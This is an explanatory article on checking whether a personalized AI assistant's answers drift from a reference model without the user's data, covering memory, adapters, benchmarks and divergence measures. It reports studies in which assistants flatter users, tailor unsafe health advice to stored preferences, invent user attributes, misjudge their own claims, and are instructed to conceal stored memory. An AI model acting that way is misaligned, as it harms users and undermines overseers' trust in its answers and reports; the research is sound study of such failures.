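# Comparing a personalized model's answers with a reference model to detect drift

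## How a personalized model comes to differ from the model it started from

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. A personalized model is a language model whose answers depend on one user's data as well as on the question. The data may be notes the system has kept from earlier conversations, a profile or a chat history. A developer may also have adjusted the model's weights (the numbers inside it that training sets) for that user alone.

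People usually want personalized answers. A vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas would rather not repeat every evening that she doesn't eat meat. But the data that improve the dinner ideas can also affect the model's answers about a medicine or a tax rule, making them less accurate or less safe. One way to detect this is to give the same query to the same model without her data and compare the two answers. The model without her data is the reference model, and its answer is the reference answer.

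### Text in front of the model, or new weights

The simpler way to personalize a model is to change its input and leave the model itself unchanged. Between conversations, the system stores text about the user, called her memory. When she types a query, software picks the stored items that look relevant and places them before the query, and the model processes everything as one document. Each word it predicts depends on all the text before it, so a note that she likes natural remedies can influence every word of a reply about tablets, even if the reply never mentions the note. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this influence is hard to confine because the shift that user data cause in the model's internal state overlaps with the part of that state that represents facts.

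The answer also depends on which stored notes the software picks. A user with forty notes may get an answer shaped by two of them, and if she rewords the question, the software may pick a different two. ChatGPT may also use remembered details when it writes web search queries, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*. The personalized model and the reference model may then be working from different web pages.

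The other route is to train the model itself further on one user's data, so that her habits are stored in the weights and the prompt doesn't need to include text about her. Retraining a full copy of a large model for every user would be far too expensive, so developers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the shared model unchanged. A common technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), LoRA adds a relatively small number of parameters to the model and trains only those, which saves time and hardware but often reduces output quality.

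Training an adapter involves far fewer numbers than training the whole model. Suppose W, one of the model's weight matrices, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapted model uses W + BA instead, where B has 4,096 rows and, for example, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training sets the 65,536 numbers in B and A and leaves the 16.8 million in W unchanged, so the adapter for W is about 0.4% of the size of W.

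A user can open her saved memory and find "prefers natural remedies" written in the text, but no one can identify a preference by inspecting an adapter's matrices B and A. In both cases, the reference model is easy to recover by leaving out the text or detaching the adapter.

### What the large assistants use in 2026

The big consumer assistants personalize a model by adding text to its input. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. OpenAI says it looks for this context only when it is likely to improve a response. The saved memories introduced in April 2024 were notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced a system in 2026 in which a background process draws on many chats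 to write an overall memory state. The process revises this state as time passes, even while the user is away, so the planned trip to Singapore later becomes a past one.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat, and paying users can also have it search past conversations. Memory is on by default for individual plans. Google's *Personal Intelligence* explains that Gemini analyses the prompt together with the user's instructions, past chats and Google apps where these could help. But the apps are not connected until the user turns this on, according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) announced a memory for details that users share in WhatsApp and Messenger chats. In Meta's example, a person's favourite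 food then turns up more often in the recipes she gets.

None of the four companies describes weights trained for a single user. Such weights may still exist, but their absence from the companies' descriptions fits the judgement of Sun and colleagues, who call personalization through the prompt the dominant form because it scales and costs little to deploy. It also fits the ideal that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes as a hope for the future in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025). In that ideal, a very small model reasons over the user's whole life as context and "the weights never customize".

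OpenAI may also use chats from personal accounts to train its models if the user leaves that setting on. Unlike personalization, this training changes the shared model for everybody, including the reference model, so comparing the personalized model with the reference model will not reveal the change.

Weights trained for a single user exist at the edges of the market. Personal AI, a small company, claims to run individual user models that it loads and unloads as needed. Thinking Machines Lab's *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a July 2026 statement, objects that most AI is made in a handful of places "and then frozen". The company builds tools that let customers train their own weights. If the customer is a firm, the adapter reflects the habits of many people.

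### Notation, drift and harmful drift

In this section, x is the query, u is the user's data and y is an answer. The probability that the personalized model answers x with y, given the user's data, is p(y|x,u), and the probability that the reference model does so is p(y|x). Sun and colleagues use the same notation. The two expressions can also stand for the models themselves. The user's data u is the text before the query when personalization works through text, or the data the developer trained the adapter on when it works through an adapter.

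Drift is a lasting change in how the personalized model answers, measured against the reference model. A single odd reply is not drift, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can give two different answers to the same question even with no user data. If the user asks again next week and the answer leans the same way, the change counts as drift. When the provider replaces the shared model with a newer one, both models' answers change together, which isn't drift in this sense.

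Drift may be good or bad. It is harmful when it makes factual claims less accurate, or the handling of risk less safe, for the user. Sun and colleagues give an exact definition of one kind of harmful drift, which they call a personalization-induced hallucination. It occurs when the most likely answer under p(y|x,u) is wrong and the most likely answer under p(y|x) is right. Their experiments show that this happens, but the definition can't serve as a detector by itself. It requires a correct answer to check against, which a researcher with a question set has and a running assistant usually lacks. It also doesn't cover advice, which may lack a needed caution even if every sentence is true. And it counts only harm, so the score leaves out cases in which the user's data turned a wrong answer into a right one.

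### Why tests before release miss it

A test set is normally a fixed list of questions with no user attached, so running a model on it measures p(y|x), the probability of answer y given question x. After release, a person with memory switched on gets answers from p(y|x,u), which also depends on u, the information about that user. Strictly speaking, a good score on a medical safety test therefore applies only to the reference model's answers.

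The obvious remedy is to test with invented users, and providers do test their memory features. Anthropic reports safeguards and evaluations for memory but doesn't describe what the evaluations measure. OpenAI names three goals for its evaluations: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current. These goals are reasonable, but a model that helped someone stop her medication because she prefers natural remedies could do well on following preferences. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap in research, where existing benchmarks test either personalized answers or factual ones, so they built their own to test both together.

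Even good tests with invented users cover only the users somebody thought to invent. OpenAI describes hundreds of millions of people and memories that span years. The u that will matter for a given person in eighteen months does not exist on release day, so developers cannot test with it.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then had several models give personal advice with and without context from these conversations and measured sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. With a memory profile of the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45% more sycophantic, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant difference. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic after synthetic conversations that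 didn't come from any participant, so some of the change can come from having any conversation in context. The group was small and the models date from 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems, but the finding that the effect varies between models still applies. A tester who saw only the answers given without context could not have told which models would change.

### An invented example

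In a hypothetical case, an assistant has three notes about a woman: she distrusts doctors, prefers natural remedies, and has kidney disease. She takes tablets for high blood pressure. On Monday she asks whether she can stop taking them now that her readings are normal. On Thursday she has a sore back and asks about ibuprofen.

| Query | Reference answer | Personalized answer |
|---|---|---|
| "My blood pressure is normal now. Can I stop my tablets?" | No, not without talking to the prescriber. The readings may be normal because the tablets are working. | Her wish to rely less on medication makes sense. Here is a plan for cutting down over two weeks, with diet changes and herbal teas. |
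| "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" | Usually yes, for a few days, at the dose on the packet and with food. | Better not, because of her kidney disease. Ibuprofen can make kidney function worse. She should ask a pharmacist about other painkillers. |

In both cases the personalized answer reverses the reference answer's health advice. The change on Monday is harmful, but the change on Thursday protects her from a reference answer that could hurt her. A detector that measured only the distance between answers could easily give the two cases the same score and flag both. If the system then replaced every flagged answer with the reference answer, it would remove the plan for stopping her tablets but also the warning about her kidneys.

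Personalization is often meant to change a model's answers substantially. *Dreaming* prints pairs of answers with and without memory to demonstrate the new system. When a user asks what to buy for underwater flash photography, ChatGPT without memory gives a general shopping list, while ChatGPT with memory names a particular trigger for the user's own camera housing. The two answers have little in common, and the one with memory is more useful.

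The woman's notes also support different answers. High blood pressure damages kidneys, so her kidney disease was a reason for more caution about the tablets, but the Monday answer ignored it and followed her taste for natural remedies. The answer can therefore depend on which notes the system stores and which it picks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health unless the user opts in. By default, her kidney disease would stay out of memory, but her liking for natural remedies might be stored as an ordinary preference. The model would then have the note that led to the harmful answer without the one that gave a reason for caution.

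### The steps of the check

A manual version of the comparison already exists. Google offers Gemini users a command, "Try without personalization", that regenerates a personalized answer without their data. ChatGPT users can open an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat and ask again there, although OpenAI reserves the right to use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations. Both depend on the user suspecting something, and the woman with the tablets has just received the answer she hoped for. Nor can she rely on the list of sources that ChatGPT may show under a reply, since by OpenAI's own account the list may leave out some of what shaped it. An automatic check would do the comparing for her, in this order:

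1. Run both models. The system sends the query about the tablets to the personalized model and to the reference model, and takes care that the user's data are the only thing that differs.
2. Compare the answers. It measures the divergence, a number for how far apart they lie, and looks at where they part: in the facts they state, or in how they handle risk.
3. Decide whether the difference matters. It has to rule out chance, and then judge whether the change leaves this particular user worse off. The plan for stopping the tablets does. The kidney warning doesn't, and only someone who has seen the note about her kidneys can tell.
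4. Act on the result. The system might withhold the plan for stopping the tablets, rewrite it or attach a caution, and it should deliver the ibuprofen answer as it stands.

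## Choosing the reference model and giving it the same query

For an assistant with memory, the usual reference model is the same model without its memory of the user. Testers can choose a different reference, and the meaning of a difference between the two models' answers depends on that choice.

### What a difference from each reference shows

If the two runs differ only in the memory, any difference beyond random variation comes from the memory. Several research groups therefore use the same model without memory as the reference. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning that four models wrote out with and without stored facts about a user, such as age, occupation or disability. These facts changed the reasoning more than a control text with no real content did. In *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory overuse in assistants, answers without memory used more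 neutral and factual wording and varied more from one related query to the next.

Switching memory off can remove instructions to the model as well as the user's data. In the experiment in *Tailored to you* (2026), the memory condition added a block to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The block contained a summary of past conversations, an instruction to tailor the response to it, and an instruction not to reveal that the model had it. If a tester deletes the whole block, a difference in the answers could come from removing the summary or the instructions. Emptying the summary but keeping the instructions isolates the effect of the data. Deleting the whole block is still the right comparison for testing how the memory feature as a whole affects a user's answers.

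When a model is personalized with an adapter, the reference is the shared model without the adapter. Differences between the two models' answers then come from the adapter's training, and some may have little to do with the user's preferences. For example, an adapter trained on short chat messages may make the model give shorter answers and leave out warnings. A second adapter of the same size, trained on text from many users, would help separate such side effects from this user's influence.

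Neither reference shows when a change began. To find out, the tester can run the query with the user's memory from March and again with today's memory. But if the woman with high blood pressure told the assistant in February that she distrusts doctors, both runs include that note, so comparing them won't reveal its effect. Always using last month's memory as the reference is riskier still, because a slow change can stay below the alarm level each month and become large over a year. A fixed early date avoids this problem but requires keeping an old copy of her memory, including notes she may since have deleted.

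Another option is to give the model a different user's data. At OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) sent the same query under different first names in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. A difference shows that the answer depends on who is asking. However, this comparison misses effects that any user's data would have, such as the rise in sycophancy that Jain and colleagues found with synthetic conversations. If an assistant flatters everyone it has notes on, both answers will be flattering, so comparing them will reveal little.

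A different, stronger model can expose errors that the user's own model makes with or without her data. But models from different training runs also differ in knowledge, style and caution, so many of the differences between their answers will have nothing to do with the user. Also running her own model without her data helps to identify which differences her data caused. If her model gives the same wrong answer with and without her data, and only the stronger model answers differently, her data are probably not the cause of the error.

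### Keeping everything else equal

Both runs need the same version of the shared model, the same system prompt apart from the user's data, the same tools and the same date. The date matters because assistants often receive it in the prompt, and "When is my tax return due?" can have different answers in January and May. The sampling settings must match too, especially temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word. Even with equal settings, two runs will differ somewhat by chance.

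Web search is harder to equalize, because the woman's notes may change the personalized model's search terms and therefore the pages it reads. The comparison measures the whole effect of her notes if each model searches for itself, but only their effect on how the model writes its answer if both models are given the same pages. A tester who runs both versions can tell whether the search or the writing caused the change.

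When the provider updates the shared model, the tester has to run the reference again on the new model and work out again how much difference is normal for that model. If the tester saved a reference answer about the tablets in June and the provider replaced the shared model in July, comparing an August personalized answer with the June reference would mix the effect of the update with the effect of the woman's notes. Any adapter also has to be retrained, because its weights are a correction to the old model's weights.

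The test set-up can itself cause differences. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and estimated how often these replies would break its content rules. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 write its own final replies again, which should have broken the rules about as often as the originals. The rates for GPT-5.5's original and repeated replies differed by a median factor of 1.2, which OpenAI considers mostly consistent with noise. OpenAI had also changed its procedure since the previous card, so it could not fairly check that card's forecasts against actual results.

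A provider could test a memory comparison the same way, by running the reference set-up on conversations from people who have memory turned off. The new answers should differ from the originals only by chance. If they differ by more than that, the set-up differs from the live product in some way other than memory.

### Queries that depend on earlier conversations

Many real queries can't be sent to the reference model unchanged. A model with the user's notes can understand "Should I take it again?", but a model without them will have to ask what "it" is, and the large difference between the two answers won't show whether the personalized model has drifted. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of how models use memory, has 1,000 questions about the user's own preferences, such as "What multi-course dining style do I enjoy?", and runs them without memory as a baseline. A model without memory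 can only guess the answers, so these questions are good for testing recall but useless for detecting drift.

The simplest solution is to exclude such queries. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept only queries that a model could answer without personal context. Eloundou and colleagues replayed only the first message of each chat, partly because a different first reply might have led the user to write a different second message. These restrictions make the comparison easier to interpret, but they limit the results to standalone queries, and someone who has discussed one illness with an assistant for a year may ask few of those.

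The alternative is to rewrite the query so that it stands alone. Suppose "it" is hawthorn extract, and the woman believes the extract brought her blood pressure down. Two rewrites are possible:

- "Should I take hawthorn extract again?"
- "Should I take hawthorn extract again, now that it has brought my blood pressure down?"

The longer version tells the reference model that the extract worked. That is her belief, but her tablets may be the real reason for the normal readings. Both models may then encourage her, and the check will show no difference. A rewriter should therefore state what "it" refers to and leave out anything the user believes about causes, effects or safety.

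That rule doesn't settle every case. The woman's notes also mention her kidney disease, and a safe answer may depend on it. If the rewriter includes it, the reference model receives part of her data, and any mistake in that note affects both answers. If the rewriter leaves it out, the check may flag the personalized answer for including a warning she needs. Running the reference model with and without the kidney disease takes more compute but shows whether it explains the difference between the answers.

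A third approach is to remove only the stored memory and keep the current conversation, so the reference model can see what "it" refers to. OpenAI's test for GPT-5.6 similarly keeps the earlier messages and regenerates only the final reply. But if the assistant praised hawthorn extract three messages earlier because of the woman's notes, that praise is still in the conversation and can influence the reference answer, so the comparison measures only what the stored memory adds to the final reply.

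### PRISK: separating the profile from the memory

Wang and colleagues built a test framework, PRISK, that runs each query with no user data, with a user profile, with retrieved memory, and with both. The profile lists ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The memory consists of synthetic conversations that touch on the query's topic but don't help answer it. For a question about the causes of the French Revolution, the example memory is that the user enjoyed the food in Paris.

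They tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba on 3,000 queries and scenarios that they had checked by hand. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Software first decides whether a query needs memory at all, so some answers in the memory condition may have had no memory behind them. PRISK measures three effects:

- **Irrelevant personalization** means bringing the user's details into an answer that doesn't need them. When a retired police officer asked how GDP differs from GNP, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined them correctly and then compared GDP to a city's crime statistics. A judge model, GPT-5.1, scored the answers.
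- **Narrowed options** means leaving out suggestions that would have been useful to the user. The score is |C ∩ A| / |A|, where A is the set of options useful to this user and C is the set the model offered her. When users asked about extra income, the answers steered women toward selling crafts and tended to leave out consulting for people in poor health.
- **Sycophancy**, in the main scores, means moving an evaluation toward the user's stated preference. A user who favoured pragmatism and found German Idealism obscure asked about Hegel, and GPT-5.4 replied that Hegel often seems to "turn insight into fog". The judge model compared such answers with a general answer to the same question.

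The averages for the 13 models are below. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more irrelevant detail, fewer useful options or more sycophancy.

| Condition | Irrelevant personalization | Narrowed options | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user data | 99.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Profile | 50.9 | 43.5 | 30.9 |
| Retrieved memory | 95.4 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Both | 54.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |

Wang and colleagues report average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These are differences in points between the top and bottom rows, allowing for rounding, not percentages of the starting score.

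The two middle rows let a tester attribute the change to the profile or the memory. With only the top and bottom rows, a tester would see the sycophancy score fall by about 62 points but wouldn't know which to remove. Removing only the profile raises the score from 25.3 to 67.3, while removing only the memory raises it to 30.9. The effects also overlap. The profile alone lowers the score by 56.0 points and the memory alone by 19.6, so if the effects simply added up, the score with both would be 11.3 instead of 25.3.

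Wang and colleagues estimated the same effects with a regression:

Y = β₀ + β₁·Profile + β₂·Memory + β₃·(Profile × Memory)

Y is the score, and Profile and Memory are 1 when the model has that kind of data and 0 when it doesn't. The full version also accounts for differences between queries and users. On the judge's five-point scale for sycophancy, β₁ was −2.08, β₂ was −0.56 and β₃ was +0.33. The positive β₃ reflects the overlap. For irrelevant personalization, memory had almost no effect on its own (−0.01).

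Some of the numbers may be unreliable. Adding a profile lowered the average score for narrowed options by 37.8 points, but the regression estimates a fall of 0.055, or 5.5 points if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.1 for irrelevant personalization in the main results but 20.0 in a test of retrieval depth that appears to use the same settings. Four models scored only 49 to 76 for sycophancy with no user data, so a low score can partly reflect the model or the judge. The direction of the effect is more certain, because adding a profile lowered every model's score on every measure.

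Not all of the changes are harmful. Adding a profile lowered accuracy on standard tests of maths, common sense and knowledge by at most 4.3%. In the sycophancy test, annotators rated the usefulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.9 without user data and 4.1 with a profile. People may not notice the shift toward their own views, or they may like it.

Two further experiments changed the user's data instead of removing them. When Wang and colleagues reversed the stated preference, 94.8% of the answers switched sides, which is strong evidence that the answers depended on the preference itself. They also took 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic answers and repeated them with 20 different sets of user data. For 57.8% of the queries, at least three quarters of the sets produced a sycophantic answer. For such queries, a run without user data would reveal the change, but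 comparing two users' sycophancy scores would reveal little because both would usually be low.

### Why the model's own account is not enough

Asking the personalized model whether its answer has drifted would take less compute but be less reliable, because the model doesn't have the reference answer to compare with and its instructions may keep it from answering openly. The system prompt in *Tailored to you*, for example, instructs the model not to reveal that it has a summary of past conversations.

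Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested a related kind of self-report. For their benchmark, MirageBench, they gave each model three facts about an invented user and asked for something personal, such as a dating profile or a description of the user's apartment. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether the three facts supported each claim about the user. Across 150 users and 12 models, 35% to 49% of each model's claims went beyond what the facts supported.

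Each model also checked its own claims. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 48.7% that way, its highest figure for any model. Kimi-K2.5 classed 58.2% of its own claims as unsupported, compared with the judge's 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two figures was −0.60, so models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to have more by the judge's count. A plausible reason is that some models apply a stricter standard to their own claims. With only 12 models, the estimate is uncertain (95% interval −0.90 to +0.06). Even so, a low self-reported rate is no evidence that a model is safer than the others.

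Self-reports worked better within a single model. When one of a model's answers had an above-median rate of unsupported claims and another had a lower rate, the model's own figures ranked the two correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A provider could therefore use self-reports to decide which answers to check first.

MirageBench measures invented claims about the user, so it provides only indirect evidence about drift. PRISK includes a more direct test, in which the model first considers whether it needs the user's data and then answers. This mostly fixed irrelevant personalization in Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score rose from 15.6 to 91.0. It helped much less with sycophancy, where GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 without user data.

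The invented claims also matter for the choice of reference. In a pilot with two fictional users, Sun, Zhang and Sheng had models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for the first time. Instructions to retain earlier attributes encouraged this growth, but the example shows how an assistant can drift because of things the user never told it. If a language model uses such a profile to rewrite queries, it could pass the same inventions to the reference model.

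### Errors that both models share

A comparison can only find differences. If the personalized model and the reference model make the same mistake, the check raises no flag.

PRISK has an example of how often a reference model can make the same mistake as the personalized one. Wang and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose cases where the community had decided they were. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash still took the poster's side in 67.5% of cases. Adding a profile raised this by 19.5, to 87.0% if the increase is in percentage points. If so, at least 54.5% of the cases went wrong in both runs (67.5 + 87.0 − 100), and a check that compared only the verdicts would have missed more than 60% of the personalized model's wrong verdicts.

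An update that makes the shared model more sycophantic adds to these shared errors, and only a comparison with the old version would reveal the change. Comparison with a stronger model from another company may expose some of these errors, but that model may have learned the same mistakes from similar training text.

### What providers report doing

Eloundou and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind on real queries. Their private data were 1.1 million first messages from ChatGPT users, sent between late 2023 and January 2024. They generated replies as if the user had a typically female or male name, or a name common in one of four racial or ethnic groups. GPT-4o then judged whether each pair of replies fitted a harmful stereotype. The researchers subtracted the rate at which pairs fitted the reverse of a stereotype, to cancel out chance differences.

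On random queries, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model tested. It was above 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the study, was asked to write a story. With GPT-4o mini, rates were roughly twice as high when the user's name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the custom instructions, a text that users write about themselves. A tester who simulates memory by pasting notes into the custom instructions could therefore underestimate memory's effect.

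OpenAI still runs related tests. The system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both list an evaluation of first-person fairness. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also had it rewrite the final replies in de-identified conversations people had with GPT-5.4, and it later did much the same for GPT-5.6. These rewriting tests use real conversations, but they compare one version of the shared model with the next. They can show that a new version produces more sexual content, as OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't isolate how a user's memory affects the answers she gets.

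I found no report of a provider comparing answers with and without memory on live personalized traffic. Other companies' system cards may describe such a comparison, and a provider could also run one without publishing it.

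## Measuring the difference in word probabilities and internal activations

After giving both models the same query, the system measures how much their answers differ. It can compare the finished texts, but it can also compare the probabilities each model computes for every possible next word, and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers computed before those probabilities. These can reveal a change that a single answer doesn't show. For example, if the woman's notes raise the chance of bad advice about her tablets from 20% to 45%, most of her answers will still look fine.

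### Scoring one text with both models

Both models score the same text, because separately written answers soon diverge and can no longer be compared word by word. The system puts the query before the personalized answer and runs both through the reference model, which generates no new text. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and the system records the probability of the token that comes next in the answer. The system then repeats the run with the user's notes included.

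*Nudging* (2024) used this procedure to compare models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The two versions disagreed more often where the raw model gave no word a high probability. A drift check might therefore give more weight to disagreements where the reference model gave one word a very high probability.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, measure the effect of a user's data on each token with the log-probability difference:

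d = log p(w | x, u, c) − log p(w | x, c)

Here w is the token and c is the part of the answer before it. If d is positive, the user's data made the token more likely. With natural logarithms, a d of 1 means the token became about 2.7 times as likely. Adding up d over all the tokens gives the log-probability difference for the whole answer. The reference run requires one extra pass through the model, often with a much shorter prompt. In the writing tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, prompts averaged 1,364 tokens with the user's history and 96 without it.

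Scoring only the personalized answer can miss a warning that the answer leaves out, because the missing words have no tokens to score. The system should also score the reference answer. If "talk to the prescriber" is likely under the reference model and very unlikely under the personalized model, the woman's notes have led the personalized model to omit the warning.

The comparison can also miss harm later in an answer, because both models are continuing the same text. After the words "Here is a plan for cutting down over two weeks", the reference model will probably predict a schedule too. Most of the difference may then fall on the opening words, and averaging over 300 tokens would dilute it to almost nothing. The highest scores and their positions are more useful than the average.

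### KL divergence

The log-probability difference covers only the token that appears in the text. KL divergence covers every token that could have appeared there. If p is the personalized model's probability for each token and q is the reference model's, then:

D(p||q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

The system takes the log-probability difference for each possible next token, multiplies it by the personalized model's probability for that token, and adds up the results. The sum is zero when the two models' distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

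Suppose an answer to the woman begins "You should" and only two words can follow. "Not" leads to "not stop taking them", and "gradually" leads to "gradually stop taking them". The reference model gives "not" a probability of 0.80, and the personalized model gives it 0.30. The KL divergence of the personalized model from the reference is:

0.30 × ln(0.30/0.80) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.20) = −0.294 + 0.877 ≈ 0.58 nats

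Now suppose the woman writes informally and the assistant has adapted to that. The reference model opens with "Hey" with probability 0.05 and otherwise with "Hello". The personalized model opens with "Hey" with probability 0.95:

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.797 − 0.147 ≈ 2.65 nats

The harmless greeting scores over four times higher than the change in medical advice. A system that ranked changes by KL divergence would flag the greeting first, because the formula uses only the probabilities of words, not their meanings. Synonyms can also raise the divergence without changing the advice, such as when the personalized model usually writes "GP" where the reference model usually writes "doctor".

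The direction of the comparison matters too. Suppose the personalized model gives "not" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.30. Then D(p||q) is 1.54 nats, but D(q||p), which weights each word by the reference model's probability, is 3.19 nats. The second figure is larger because the reference model usually writes "not" and the personalized model rarely does. D(q||p) is therefore more sensitive to missing warnings.

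### Separating style from substance

How often differences in style outweigh differences in content depends on what changed the model. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that training a base model to be an assistant shifted only a small fraction of tokens, mainly stylistic ones such as discourse markers, transitional words and safety disclaimers. Other kinds of training affect content more. In *ADEPT* (2025), further training on medicine mostly shifted medical terms. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), training models to reason shifted words tied to calculation, tracking constraints and making decisions.

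Those three studies changed models through general training, not for one user. Zhang and colleagues argue that in personalization, stylistic tokens matter more when a model writes in the user's voice, while tokens that carry information matter more in conversation. An assistant mostly converses, so the greeting example may exaggerate how often style dominates, though one greeting is still enough to distort a ranking by KL divergence.

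A partial remedy is to score only the tokens that carry a claim, such as "not", a dose or a number of days. This excludes the greeting and keeps the 0.58 nats for "not". But the system must first find those tokens, and the log-probability difference can only narrow the search.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the method finds words that depend on the user. GPT-4o wrote 100 short answers for invented people and marked the words that reflected each person, and human annotators checked the marks. The answers had about 800 tokens, about 200 of them personal. Treating every token with d above 1 as personal worked better than asking a model to pick out the personal words or matching words between the profile and the answer. Word matching found only 26.5% of the personal tokens. It fails when, for example, the profile includes "I like to sew" and the answer mentions stitching. The researchers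 deliberately made personal and ordinary words easy to tell apart, so the method may do worse on real conversations.

*SteerX* (2025) uses the same difference to select tokens, taking either those above a fixed cut-off or the highest-scoring few per cent. Both methods are meant to make models more personal, so they treat a high score as useful. In the examples above, "gradually" has a d of 1.25 and "Hey" has a d of 2.94, so a cut-off of 1 would select both. The score helps locate the effect of the user's data, but a separate check is needed to determine whether that effect is harmful.

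Another remedy is to subtract the shift typical of the user's style. The system could measure how her notes change the answers to many harmless queries, and count only the change beyond that. If almost every answer now starts with "Hey", the greeting's 2.65 nats would cancel out. But harmful changes can be typical too. If the assistant has dropped "check with your doctor" from most answers, the system would treat the missing warning as part of her style.

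A tester could instead leave the style notes in both runs, so that both models use "Hey". This works for a note such as "likes informal greetings", but not for "keep it short and skip the disclaimers", which affects both style and how the model handles risk.

### The shift in internal activations

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Sun and colleagues describe the effect of the user's data as a shift in these numbers:

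v = h(x,u) − h(x)

Here h(x,u) is the activation with the user's data and h(x) is the activation without them. If the woman's notes didn't affect how the model processed her question at that layer, v would be zero.

Sun and colleagues tested whether personalization shifts a model's internal activations more when it produces a false answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer factual questions with and without a user's history, and averaged the last layer's activations over each answer. They compared the two averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as the directions diverge. False personalized answers had lower similarity, and so a larger shift, than true ones (p < 0.001).

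They conclude that the errors come from a distortion inside the model rather than noise in its choice of words. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two activations came from different texts. A false personalized answer has to differ from a correct reference answer, while a true one will usually resemble it, and different words produce different activations even without a distortion. Running the same answer through both models would remove this problem.

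Sun and colleagues did use the same answer in both runs when they chose which layer to examine. At each layer, they extracted the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens and calculated the perplexity, which is low when the model finds those tokens likely:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability of token t. They then calculated the relative change caused by the user's history:

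Δ = |PPL(with history) − PPL(without history)| / PPL(with history)

They ranked the layers by this change separately for questions where the history prevented a correct answer and questions where it made one possible, then combined the two rankings. This selected layer 25 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 43 in Qwen2.5 14B, all late in their models.

Δ is suitable for choosing a layer but would be a poor drift score, because a harmful change always scores below 1 while the score for a helpful change has no upper limit. For example, if the history raises the perplexity of a correct answer from 2 to 4, Δ is 0.5, but if it lowers the perplexity from 4 to 2, Δ is 1.

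### The factuality probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Sun and colleagues trained one to predict whether personalization is distorting a fact. It uses the chosen layer's activation at the final token, h′, in a logistic regression:

p̂ = σ(Wh′ + b)

The probe learns W and b during training, and the function σ converts its raw score to a number between 0 and 1. The positive examples were factual questions that the model got wrong because of the user's history, and the negative examples were questions that it could answer correctly only with that history. The training half of the benchmark has 250 factual and 250 personal questions, so the probe had at most 250 examples of each kind.

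The paper's Appendix C plots the probe's accuracy by layer for three models, without giving exact values. Accuracy is close to chance in the early layers, rises quickly in the middle ones and stays at what Sun and colleagues call a high level in the later ones.

They also used the probe in a system that corrects answers by steering the activations, and the results give indirect evidence that the probe is useful. On factual and personal questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the system averaged between 52.6% and 60.8% with the trained probe, depending on how they personalized the model, and between 17.2% and 31.0% with a random predictor instead.

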